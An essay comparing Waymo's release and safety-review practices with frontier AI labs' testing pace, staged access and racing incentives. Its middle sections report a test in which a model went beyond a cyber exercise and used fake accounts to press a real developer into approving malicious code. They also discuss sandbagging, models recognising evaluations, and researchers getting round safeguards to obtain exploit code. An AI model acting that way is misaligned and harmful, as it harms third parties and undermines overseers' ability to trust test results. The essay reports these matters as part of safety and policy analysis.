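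Their argument is weaker for deliberate misuse. A bank has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on a model, but a criminal who wants to break into the bank can use it as soon as they have access. In July 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its rules for dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra, released after an ordinary interval of 56 days, did reach it.

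Both labs have responded by separating access to these abilities from access to the rest of the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable was open to everyone, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered queries on some risky topics. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos, and at first let only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers use it. By November Anthropic was letting more organisations apply for access, including biomedical researchers. Waymo similarly let the public ride on city streets for five years before opening the freeways. Anthropic widened access to Mythos within months, while releasing two new versions of the model.

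## How much checking fits between two releases?

Waymo, OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves when a new version is ready. Waymo describes its procedure in detail but doesn't publish the pass marks. OpenAI and Anthropic let some outsiders test their models, but in 2026 some of these outside reviews of Anthropic's models appeared only after the next model had launched.

### Waymo's readiness review

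Waymo has to make a new decision about safety readiness whenever it upgrades the software, makes a major hardware change, removes the safety driver, or significantly expands the roads and conditions in which its cars operate (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*).

The question is whether the version is free of unreasonable risk, which is the car industry's usual definition of safety. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

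1. Waymo sets targets in advance. Each test method has an owner on the staff, who recommends a target. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the recommendations, and the Safety Board, a group of executives, approves them.
2. The owners evaluate the new version against twelve criteria, and each writes a report.
3. The steering committee questions the owners and drafts a recommendation.
4. The Safety Board decides whether to release the version, and how widely.
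5. Other teams watch the version on the road and can suspend all or part of the service.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, with the worst plausible harm from each |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what damage would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable test for each written requirement |
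| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that another road user starts, compared with a reference model of driver behaviour |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Performance on traffic rules, in set scenarios and on the road |
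| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new kinds turn up |
| Conservative severity | Each reported bug, graded by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Risks that stay above "very low" after a fix, with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | New problems in cars already on the road |

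The predicted collision rate lets Waymo estimate how a version will perform before it has driven far. Engineers start from recordings of earlier driving on public roads. Where a safety driver took over, they simulate what the car would have done without the takeover, using a model of how the people around it would have reacted. If the simulated car hits something, they estimate how bad the crash would have been. They also check the simulator against real cars on a closed course, for example during hard braking. The weakest part is the model of other people, and Webb and colleagues concede that both this model and the human benchmark involve "a fair degree of uncertainty".

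When Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, its cars had driven 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver. That was far too few to compare the cars' injury rate with that of human drivers.

### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

The executives on the Safety Board weigh the twelve criteria by judgement instead of adding up scores, and no criterion outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues note that a single event can still block a release or restrict one already on the road, and that both have happened.

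The board can also approve a version with limits. It can prohibit driving in dense fog, send the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total miles, and divide those miles among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one. Total harm depends on miles driven as well as the crash rate, so a mileage cap limits the harm if a version turns out worse than expected.

Waymo also keeps a safety case. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) defines this as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company determines that a driverless system is safe enough for public roads. Within Waymo, specialists separate from the testing staff write the case, and another reviewer looks for bias.

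Outsiders can read the criteria, but the 2025 paper deliberately omits the targets. For example, they know that Waymo predicts a collision rate but not what rate would make the board refuse a release. Looking at other companies' practice doesn't help either, because the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness, as Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges.

Outsiders can check more after a release. Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA, and in California the DMV has to approve where and under what conditions the cars operate. A Waymo filing with the state's utilities commission includes one such approval, from November 21, 2025, with a map. The software that the DMV barred from freeways in November 2026 had presumably passed Waymo's internal review.

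### A driving system replaced every 49 days

Suppose Waymo replaced its driving system every 49 days, the median interval that ARK calculated for OpenAI's models. At 4 million miles a week, each version would cover 28 million miles before its successor arrived. If nobody died in that time, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the death rate:

3 ÷ 28 million miles = 10.7 deaths per 100 million miles

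Human drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a software version drove for seven weeks without a death, Waymo could be 95% confident only that it was less than ten times as deadly as human drivers. A version exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 74% chance of finishing the seven weeks without a death. That chance would be 54% for a version twice as deadly and 22% for one five times as deadly.

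Injuries are common enough to be much more useful. At the rates in Waymo's published comparison, human drivers would have about 106 injury crashes over 28 million miles and Waymo's cars about 19. That difference is easy to detect, but Waymo also needs to know whether a new version is worse than the last one, which is harder. A version with an injury crash rate 50% higher than its predecessors' would have about 28 crashes instead of 19. A standard statistical test would detect that increase only about 60% of the time, even with all the data collected by the day Waymo retired the version.

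Simulation is faster. In 2020 Waymo was simulating millions of driverless miles a day, and at two million a day it could cover 28 million in two weeks. Such tests fit easily into seven weeks, but confirming the simulator's accuracy from real deaths would take far longer.

### When evidence from earlier versions carries over

Any company would reuse some earlier work when checking a new version. Waymo combines tests of the new configuration with road data from earlier ones that its engineers judge still behave similarly in relevant ways. It also reuses some simulated collision scenarios from earlier releases, as *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes.

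How much this helps depends on how similar the versions are. In a hypothetical case, ten earlier versions each drove 28 million miles without a death, and the eleventh then did the same. The table shows the limit on the eleventh version's death rate if engineers count each earlier mile in full, in part or not at all.

| Weight of each earlier mile | Miles that count | Upper limit on death rate, compared with human drivers |
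|---|---|---|
| None | 28 million | 9.8 times |
| A quarter | 98 million | 2.8 times |
| Half | 168 million | 1.6 times |
| Full | 308 million | 0.9 times |

The same record can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on how much weight its miles are given. Engineers have to justify that weight from what they changed. A new rule for emergency vehicles should leave most ordinary driving as it was. Retraining a large neural network is a harder case, because it could alter behaviour in situations that nobody meant to touch. Waymo's move from many small models to a few large ones has probably made the weight harder to justify.

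Old evidence is of little use for a new task. Waymo couldn't tell from good driving on surface streets how its cars would handle a closed freeway lane. Old evidence may also not apply after a sensor or vehicle changes, which is why Waymo brings back safety drivers when it introduces a new car. And data from before a fix can't show that the fix works, as Waymo found when the construction-zone fault returned.

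### Testing at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's staff test each frontier model under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders also contribute, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some run their own tests, some review OpenAI's methods, and some are subject experts who try the model on problems from their field.

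Outside groups tested whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or help with cyberattacks. The groups included METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and SecureBio, which tests knowledge of virology. OpenAI gave testers early versions, some without the usual safeguards, because safeguards can hide a model's abilities. Several groups could also read the model's reasoning.

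OpenAI still controls what the public learns. Testers sign confidentiality agreements and need written approval before they publish, and anything an unreleased model produces is confidential under their contracts. OpenAI offers to pay them, but the payment never depends on the result. OpenAI also decides whether to release a model, and its internal tests can stop a launch, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

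Anthropic's approach looks more like Waymo's safety case. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the dangers of misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is a chain of numbered claims, each with its own evidence. One claim is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment it already knows about. Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, when its own staff start using them.

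A weak safety argument does not automatically stop a release. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the third version of its safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Waymo's board also uses its discretion, but a regulator can overrule it by revoking a permit.

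### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that GPT-4 had gone through six months of safety testing, while testers of o3 had only days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said the work was less thorough and had too few resources. OpenAI had promised to train models on dangerous material to find out the worst they could do, but had reportedly done this only with older, weaker models. It also tested intermediate versions instead of the final model, which a former employee called bad practice.

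OpenAI replied that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can justify a shorter testing period when a computer can run and mark the tests, but it helps much less when a biologist has to spend a week trying to get dangerous advice out of a model. METR wrote at the time that it had tested o3 before its release in a relatively short period and with only simple tools.

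The two figures may not measure the same thing. Six months was the whole testing period for GPT-4, while the days for o3 seem to be the time some testers had. OpenAI can also take longer when it chooses. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model that it could not recall after release, it did carry out the special training on dangerous material, and outside reviewers spent several weeks on the method.

Comparable figures for 2026 are scarce because the companies name their testers more often than they disclose how many days each had. Publication dates give a rough idea of the pace. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on February 5, and METR (2026) published its review of the company's report on that model's sabotage risk on March 12, exactly halfway to the launch of Opus 4.7, while later reviews took longer.

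| Outside check of an Anthropic model | Model launched | Check published | Days after launch | Next flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the sabotage risk of Opus 4.6 | February 5 | March 12 | 35 | April 16 |
| UK AI Security Institute on Mythos 5 and cyberattacks | June 9 | August 4 | 56 | September 1 |
| METR on misalignment, August risk report | June 9 | October 20 | 133 | September 1 |
| METR on automated research, August risk report | June 9 | November 5 | 149 | September 1 |

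Testing may have finished well before these dates. The last two reviews cover the company's models as of July, including Mythos 5. Still, anyone who waited for METR's view on misalignment before using Mythos 5 would have got it seven weeks after its successor came out.

A short release interval doesn't by itself force a developer to test quickly. A lab could test every model for six months and still release one every two months by keeping three finished models in testing at once. The public would always use a model that was at least six months old. The lab would also have finished two or three successors before it saw how the first one behaved in public, so it would correct mistakes more slowly through iterative deployment.

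METR (2026) would rather separate the checks from the releases, and considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than a report on one model at its public launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) piloted this idea by assessing the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 partway through, the assessment didn't have to start again.

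### Why language models are harder to test

Waymo can list the roads, speeds and weather in which its cars will drive, but a language model's operating conditions include whatever a user types. OpenAI can test a model on virology and cyberattacks because it already worries about them, but it can't list every job that people will give the model in its first week.

A human baseline is hard to define even for driving. Webb and colleagues rejected the ordinary driving test as too easy, and thought that avoiding the mistakes of drunk or distracted drivers was not enough. Waymo settled on a driver who behaves safely in the particular conditions, and had to work out separate benchmarks for different places. A language model would need a baseline for every kind of work it does. For biological weapons, OpenAI instead asked experts how much closer the model could bring a motivated beginner to carrying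 out the task. The experts tried their own scenarios and scored the help they got. Their scores are useful evidence, but unlike crash rates, which count events, they are opinions about a hypothetical beginner.

The most serious difference is that a language model may change its behaviour when it detects a test. OpenAI calls one form of this "sandbagging", where a model deliberately hides what it can do. Anthropic says in the limitations of its risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

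A test in the summer of 2026 shows why this matters. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the public version's safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

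Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if training is the reason, but it may not if the models recognised the test.

More testing alone can't establish how often a model will fail in use. If a newer model had completed 43 runs without an incident, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 7%, and a lab could quickly lower that limit with more runs. But the rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it doesn't, the extra runs only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely. Waymo's simulator can also be wrong about traffic, but Waymo can check the simulator's predictions against later crashes.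 When a model gives bad advice or secretly sabotages work, a lab often has no comparable incidents to count.

### METR's October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) gave METR's judgement of the August report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

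Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe, but only until models become more capable, just as a car that can't exceed ten miles an hour is safe only until it can go faster. Anthropic has launched two more flagship models since July. Its case for safety rests partly on experience with earlier models, and the report concedes that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Evidence from earlier models is therefore weakest when a new model is much more capable than the last.

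Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and set out the principle that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. METR used extensive private data for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's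 early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that the equivalent section in February's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

METR has gained access to evidence that the public cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's reading of it.

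Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that it was too early to talk of auditing because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that a model learned to pass them during training. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too and rival labs can copy methods that work.

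## What would Waymo's pace mean for a language model?

Slower releases would leave more time for checking, and Waymo is the usual example of a company that moved slowly. For a language model, "Waymo's pace" could mean several things. The developer could keep a finished model from the public for years, release it but let the number of users grow slowly, or open it to more people only after it has done well with fewer.

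### Holding a model back for twelve years

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public 11 years and 9 months after Google's car project began. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If it had held the model back for another 11 years and 9 months, the public would have got it in December 2034. By then, at the 2026 pace of one flagship every two months, OpenAI would have finished about seventy newer models.

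That calculation treats GPT-4 as equivalent to Google's self-driving project in January 2009, before it had a car. Counting from a point earlier than GPT-4 gives much less dramatic dates.

| Starting point for OpenAI | Waymo's wait from a similar point | Public release at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Company founded, December 2015 | 11 years 9 months | September 2027 |
| GPT-1, June 2018 | About 10 years | Mid-2028 |
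| Transformers, June 2017 | 15 years | June 2032 |
| GPT-4 ready to launch, March 2023 | 11 years 9 months | December 2034 |

Counted from the founding of the company, OpenAI's first chatbot would have come out in September 2027, nearly five years later than ChatGPT did.

Even the earlier dates may overstate the delay for a model that already works. GPT-4 in early 2023 was more like Waymo's minivans of late 2019, which were carrying selected riders with nobody at the wheel. Waymo needed about another year to open that service to everyone. OpenAI reportedly spent six months testing GPT-4, so matching that year would have taken roughly six months more.

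Before Waymo opened its service to the public, its cars drove millions of miles on public roads with safety drivers. A developer that withholds a language model from everyone outside the company gains no comparable experience, however long it waits. The closest equivalent to a safety driver is a person who checks each answer before anything depends on it, and a developer can't learn much from such people without letting some of them use the model.

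### Letting use grow slowly

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold, from 50,000 to 500,000, in the 22 months or so to late March 2026, according to Oh, in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The doubling time follows from the logarithm of the growth:

22 months × ln(2) / ln(10) = 6.6 months

The average doesn't show that Waymo's growth slowed. Its rides doubled every 4.7 months until April 2025 and then took 11 months to double again, based on the April figure in InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

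ChatGPT had a million users five days after its launch in November 2022, and UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. It reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The latest figure, from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 3, 2026), is over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of whom pay.

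ChatGPT's present growth rate is unremarkable compared with Waymo's. It had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, after growing by a third in most of a year, a doubling time of about 20 months. Growth has been faster lately, and ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT added 200 million users in two months, which would double the total in under eight months. The two services differ mainly in size, and ChatGPT gained most of its lead in its first weeks. Even if every Waymo ride carried a different customer, ChatGPT would have about 2,400 times as many weekly users.

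So a cap on growth would mean very different things depending on where it started:

- If OpenAI had stopped at the first million users and then let the number double every 6.6 months, ChatGPT would have had about 150 million weekly users by December 2026. It would reach 1.2 billion in August 2028, less than two years late.
- If ChatGPT had followed Waymo's whole curve, with one user for each ride, it would have reached 50,000 weekly users in mid-2026 and 500,000 in spring 2028. Doubling every 6.6 months from there, it would reach 1.2 billion in mid-2034. At Waymo's slower recent rate of 11 months, the date would be 2038.

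The main benefit of slow growth is that fewer people encounter a fault before the developer fixes it. Suppose a fault harms one user in a million each week, and the developer notices after ten cases and needs four more weeks to fix it.

| Weekly users | Time until the tenth case | Cases by the time of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 weeks | 14 |
| 150 million | 11 hours | 610 |
| 1.2 billion | 1.4 hours | 4,810 |

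The large service finds the fault almost at once but harms over 300 times as many people, because the repair takes just as long. Waymo's small fleet limited this kind of harm for years, whether or not that was the purpose. A new language model starts with its predecessor's users. Three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. By February 2026, Waymo had given just over 20 million rides in total (Waymo, 2026).

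Capping the number of users does little to prevent harm that one user can do alone. If a model can help someone break into a power company, a million users is far too many, and the risk depends on who they are.

### Widening access in steps

Waymo usually relaxed one limit at a time, and AI developers have tried something similar at least twice.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest. A language model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and a model with more of them is usually more capable. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It planned to release the largest, with 1.5 billion, a few months later, but warned in August that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan.

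Nothing did, and OpenAI released the largest model on November 5, about nine months after the first. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) shows how the press reacted. The staged release was a real attempt at permission in steps, but other developers had released larger models since August, so withholding GPT-2 no longer kept that level of ability from anyone. OpenAI finished the staged release anyway, to give other developers a test case.

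The release of Anthropic's Mythos models is a harder test because the danger was better documented. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model for defence. Anthropic had no plan for a general release.

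| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| June 9 | Everyone, as Fable 5 with safeguards; vetted partners, as Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | No customers, after a US government order |
| June 26 | Some US organisations, as Mythos 5 |
| July 1 | Everyone again, as Fable 5 |
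| August 21 | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, without direct access to it |
| October 6 | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |
| November 9 | Security and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 |
| November 30 | Verified US public-sector security teams, through a government cloud service |

Access widened quickly. A public version came 63 days after the first restricted release, whereas Waymo took three and a half years to go from its Phoenix pilot to public driverless rides. The restriction was still useful, because the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June 2, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the defenders' head start would have been short in any case.

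It is less clear that good results at one step justified the next. Anthropic required strong safeguards before releasing a public version, and on June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it judged its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. This was partly because on June 2 it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it then gave up some precision to release the model sooner, setting Fable 5's safeguards so broadly that they catch many harmless questions about biology and chemistry.

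Anthropic did have test results. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safeguards across a whole range of dangerous tasks. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. But Anthropic could learn little about misuse from the partners' two months with Mythos Preview, because it had chosen partners unlikely to misuse the model. Waymo could learn more about later riders from its early ones, because both groups wanted to get across Phoenix.

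Government export controls forced the step back on June 12. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials responded by barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. It objected that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

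OpenAI uses a similar system of vetted access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol broadly on July 9, so that restriction was brief as well.

### A withheld model still works inside the company

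A developer can use an unreleased language model for programming and research from the day it is ready, whereas a robotaxi that Waymo keeps off the road can't help design the next one. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for software flaws for weeks before it announced the model. Before the November release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the models helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, according to the company. Its protein designers had earlier used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold.

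A lab can release models slowly and still develop them quickly. If it kept GPT-4's successors to itself until 2034, it could use each one to help build the next, and could give its researchers computing power that would otherwise serve customers. The gap between the lab's models and those the public knew about would grow each year. Outsiders would have less chance to find faults, and a rule that covered only public releases would not apply to the most capable models.

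But the lab would learn nothing from customers about where its models fail, and the lost revenue would probably slow its research unless it had a parent as rich as Alphabet.

Anyone who wants slower development, rather than slower release, would have to limit training or internal deployment directly. The June order restricted some use inside Anthropic as well as outside, almost by accident. It applied to foreign nationals on the company's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). US citizens on the staff could presumably keep using the model.

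### Going back a step

Granting permission in steps works best if a developer can withdraw it, as Waymo did when it took its whole fleet off freeways in November 2026. A model that runs on its developer's computers is at least as easy to restrict. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and announced that it was removing access the same day.

The developer of an open-weight model, however, can't delete the copies people have downloaded or force anyone to install a correction. Each stage of GPT-2's release was therefore permanent. If the 774-million-parameter version had proved dangerous in September 2019, OpenAI could have cancelled the next version but not recalled that one. A careful developer of open-weight models would need most of its evidence before the first download, while Waymo could gather much of its evidence after deployment.

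Hosting a model doesn't make every consequence reversible either. Switching it off won't repair a network that someone has already broken into. A competitor may also have trained its own model on the outputs, a practice called distillation, which Fable 5's filters are meant to detect. From August, Anthropic reduced these risks by giving more customers only the results of a defined task, such as a list of suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user who can't prompt the model can't steer it towards an attack.

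### The cost of waiting

The best-known argument against delay is RAND's 2017 report on self-driving cars, *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares road deaths under three policies, which allow self-driving cars onto the market once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Nobody knew when the cars would arrive, how fast people would adopt them or how fast they would improve, so Kalra and Groves varied all three across 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

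Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios over 15 years and in every scenario over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the 15-year saving at thousands of lives. Over 30 years, waiting led to over half a million more deaths in the worst case and made little difference in the best.

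A much simpler calculation shows how this happens. The numbers are illustrative, apart from the first, which is close to the US total for 2015 in *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017):

- People kill 35,000 people a year on the roads if they do all the driving.
- Self-driving cars take over another 2% of all driving each year after their introduction.
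- Under the early policy, they arrive now, start out 10% safer than people and improve steadily until they are 90% safer after 20 years.
- Under the late policy, testing makes them 90% safer in only 15 years, and they arrive then.

Over 30 years the early policy saves about 256,000 lives and the late one about 76,000. The early policy saves more because its cars are mediocre only while they are rare, and are excellent by the time they are common. The late policy's cars are excellent from their first day, but there are few of them for years. Even if the early cars started out 10% more dangerous than human drivers and reached the same level after 20 years, the early policy would save about 246,000 lives. There would be about 35 extra deaths in the first year, because the cars would do so little of the driving.

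Something like this must be true of many uses of language models. A person who gets a useful answer about a medical symptom in 2023 is better off than one who has to wait until 2034, and occasional errors in letters or spreadsheets are worth tolerating to learn how to prevent them. But language models have no baseline like road deaths, so nobody can properly weigh the benefits of early release against the harms.

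### When errors can't be undone

Several of the assumptions behind the RAND result fail for the worst things a language model might do.

Road deaths add up one crash at a time, so better years later can outweigh a bad year for early cars. A catastrophe may kill more people than early introduction saves. In the simple calculation, early introduction saves 180,000 lives. If it also risked killing everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people, a probability of 1 in 45,000 would be enough for the expected deaths to cancel that gain. Early AI might save far more lives than early robotaxis, for example through new medicines. If it saved ten million, the break-even risk would be about 1 in 800, which current tests still can't rule out.

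By this arithmetic, delay is worthwhile only if it makes the catastrophe less likely. Withholding a model for a year doesn't reduce that risk by itself, and a delay helps little if someone else releases a model with the same ability in the meantime.

The RAND model also depends on engineers learning from crashes and making the next version safer. An engineered pandemic would leave no comparable chance to try again. The worst harm a robotaxi could do also stays about the same from one version to the next, whereas a new language model is usually more capable as well as better behaved, so the worst harm it could do may grow even as ordinary errors become rarer.

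Finally, early mistakes do little harm in the RAND scenarios because people adopt the cars gradually. People adopted ChatGPT much faster, and a new version now reaches most of its users within days. A developer could limit how many people can use a new version at first, but for the most dangerous abilities even a few users may be too many.

Still, it is better to release a model's ordinary abilities early, for the reasons Kalra and Groves give, and widen access to its few dangerous ones slowly than to hold back the whole model for twelve years. Anthropic attempts this by keeping Mythos separate from Fable. The arrangement is only as safe as the filters between the two, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about those filters within three days of the launch.

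## Does competition between companies rule out a slower pace?

Waymo came out ahead in the robotaxi race after letting a rival go first in San Francisco, which casts some doubt on the view that no AI lab can slow down alone. Many people conclude this because a lab that withholds a dangerous ability gives its rivals time to sell it first. Each lab might prefer that they were all careful, but one that was careful by itself would lose customers, staff and investors to the rest.

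### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a simple mathematical model:

- Several teams (n of them) compete to build the first very powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
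- A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e is the enmity between teams. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

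In an example with five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All five start at complete safety, and one considers cutting its safety from 1 to 0.99. The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ 2, or 0.005. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so the expected gain is also 0.005. The cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the one race in five that the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.002. The gain is larger than the loss, so every team makes the cut, and then each has the same reason to cut again.

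Winning becomes less valuable as safety falls, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / µ = 1 / n

s = µ / (e × n) = 2 / 5 = 0.4

The chance of disaster is now 60%, and each team wins one race in five, as it did when they were all completely safe. With only two teams, the loss from the first cut would have been 0.01 × ½, or 0.005, the same as the gain, so neither team would have had a reason to make it.

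The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, although extra teams can lower it when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. The race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead. When everyone knows, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With enmity at e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while one that is 1 ahead can be completely safe.

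Frontier AI looks like the bottom row of the table. Public benchmarks show roughly who is ahead, and the lead on Epoch AI's index was changing about every 53 days up to June 2026. The percentages mean little, because nobody has measured µ or e for real companies. The model also covers only a single race, with one winner and no regulator.

### Who suffers when a company cuts corners?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this model assumes a disaster leaves every team with nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of a very large shared disaster may not make companies wait. In ordinary investment theory, a company has more reason to delay an irreversible decision when a mistake would cost more. But in the paper's model of a race where the first company gains a large advantage, companies can end up deploying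 early however large the catastrophe is.

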